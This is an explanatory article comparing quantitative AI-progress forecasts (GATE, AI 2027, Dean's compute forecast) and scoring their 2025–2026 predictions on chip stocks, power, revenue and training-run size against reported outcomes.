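The constant θ sets the overall productivity of research, φ describes how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises, and λ describes the return to extra spending. If φ and λ are both 1, keeping the same growth rate after a tenfold efficiency gain takes ten times as much research spending. GATE can include a ceiling on efficiency, in which case growth slows as software approaches it.

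More effective compute lets AI do more work, which raises output and provides more money for the chips and research that increase effective compute further. GATE models automation using the "FLOP gap" from Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, the transition to AI that can do essentially all work. The gap is the increase in effective compute between the point where AI starts to automate more tasks and the point where it can do them all. If the gap is 10,000-fold, training compute crosses it in about three years at 22.5-fold growth a year, or just under four at 11-fold.

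In GATE, a single planner chooses investment to maximise the long-term value of everyone's consumption. The results show how much investment might be worthwhile under given assumptions. Real companies may invest very different amounts because they face lenders, competitors and uncertain demand.

The AI 2027 scenario, published by AI Futures Project in April 2025, starts from the physical supply of chips. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) multiplied a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chip efficiency by 1.65-fold growth in chip production to estimate that the stock of computing capacity would grow about 2.25-fold a year. He expected the leading company's share of that stock to grow 1.5-fold a year, so its own capacity would grow 3.4-fold. He expected revenue to pay for this by rising from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027.

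In AI 2027, AI speeds up further AI progress mainly by improving algorithms. AI 2027 assumes that AI makes research progress four times as fast in the first quarter of 2027. If efficiency would otherwise triple each year, it would grow 81-fold a year at that pace (3^4). By the end of 2027, progress is 2,000 times as fast, so effective compute depends far more on the assumed effect of AI on research than on the hardware forecast.

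The group's newer model estimates this feedback partly from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gives one author's central assumptions as an uplift of 2 that month, with the uplift minus 1 doubling every five months. The uplift would then reach 3 after five months, 5 after ten and 20 after about 21. He took an uplift of 20 as roughly the point where AI could replace a company's human programmers. A separate method helps to estimate when AI will reach a given capability by using revenue, which has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In GATE, by contrast, extra output pays for more computing.

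### The record for 2025 and 2026

GATE is a tool for comparing scenarios, so it has no single forecast to check. AI 2027 made specific predictions, and most of those about hardware have held up well.

| | AI 2027 forecast | Outcome or best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20.5 million |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | About 50 million |
| Capacity produced in 2025 | 11 million H100e | 13.7 million |
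| Power for AI data centres, end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | About 30 gigawatts |
| Leading company's computing costs, 2026 | $30–40 billion | About $50 billion, OpenAI's plan |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Largest training run by February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26, largest publicly known |

The forecast for the 2025 stock was close partly because two errors offset each other. Dean started with 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, compared with 6.7 million in Epoch AI's sales data, which leave out chips sold before 2022. He then expected the stock to grow 2.1-fold in 2025, but it tripled. He was right that memory and packaging would limit production at first, but he thought it very unlikely that processor wafers would limit it before 2028. TSMC was already describing its wafer supply as the main bottleneck in January 2026.

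His power forecast was about half the 30 gigawatts that Europe 2031 gives for the start of 2026, probably because he expected chips and data centres to use less electricity per H100e. Revenue grew faster than he expected. Anthropic's annualised revenue was reportedly close to $45 billion by May 2026, matching his forecast of the leading company's revenue for all of 2026.

The prediction about the size of training runs was the furthest off, although companies may have kept larger runs secret. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that no leading company had completed a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. This makes the 4- to 5-fold yearly trend a less reliable guide to recent growth. Developers' total capacity kept rising quickly, but they seem to have put more of it into experiments, post-training and inference instead of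 a single very large run.

The group estimated that AI progress in 2025, averaged across categories, was about 65 per cent as fast as AI 2027 had predicted. Counting each prediction equally raised the average to 75 per cent, partly because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing capacity. By mid-2026, the group's overall estimate was 70 to 90 per cent. The group was scoring its own predictions, and the result depends on which ones it includes. But capability and research speed were clearly harder to forecast than chip supply.

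Forecasts beyond 2027 disagree more about hardware. Europe 2031 projects that yearly growth in AI computing will slow from about 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of lithography machines, but still puts AI capacity at 370 gigawatts that year. The IEA expects all the world's data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. Data centres do not always draw their full capacity, but that cannot plausibly explain such a large difference.
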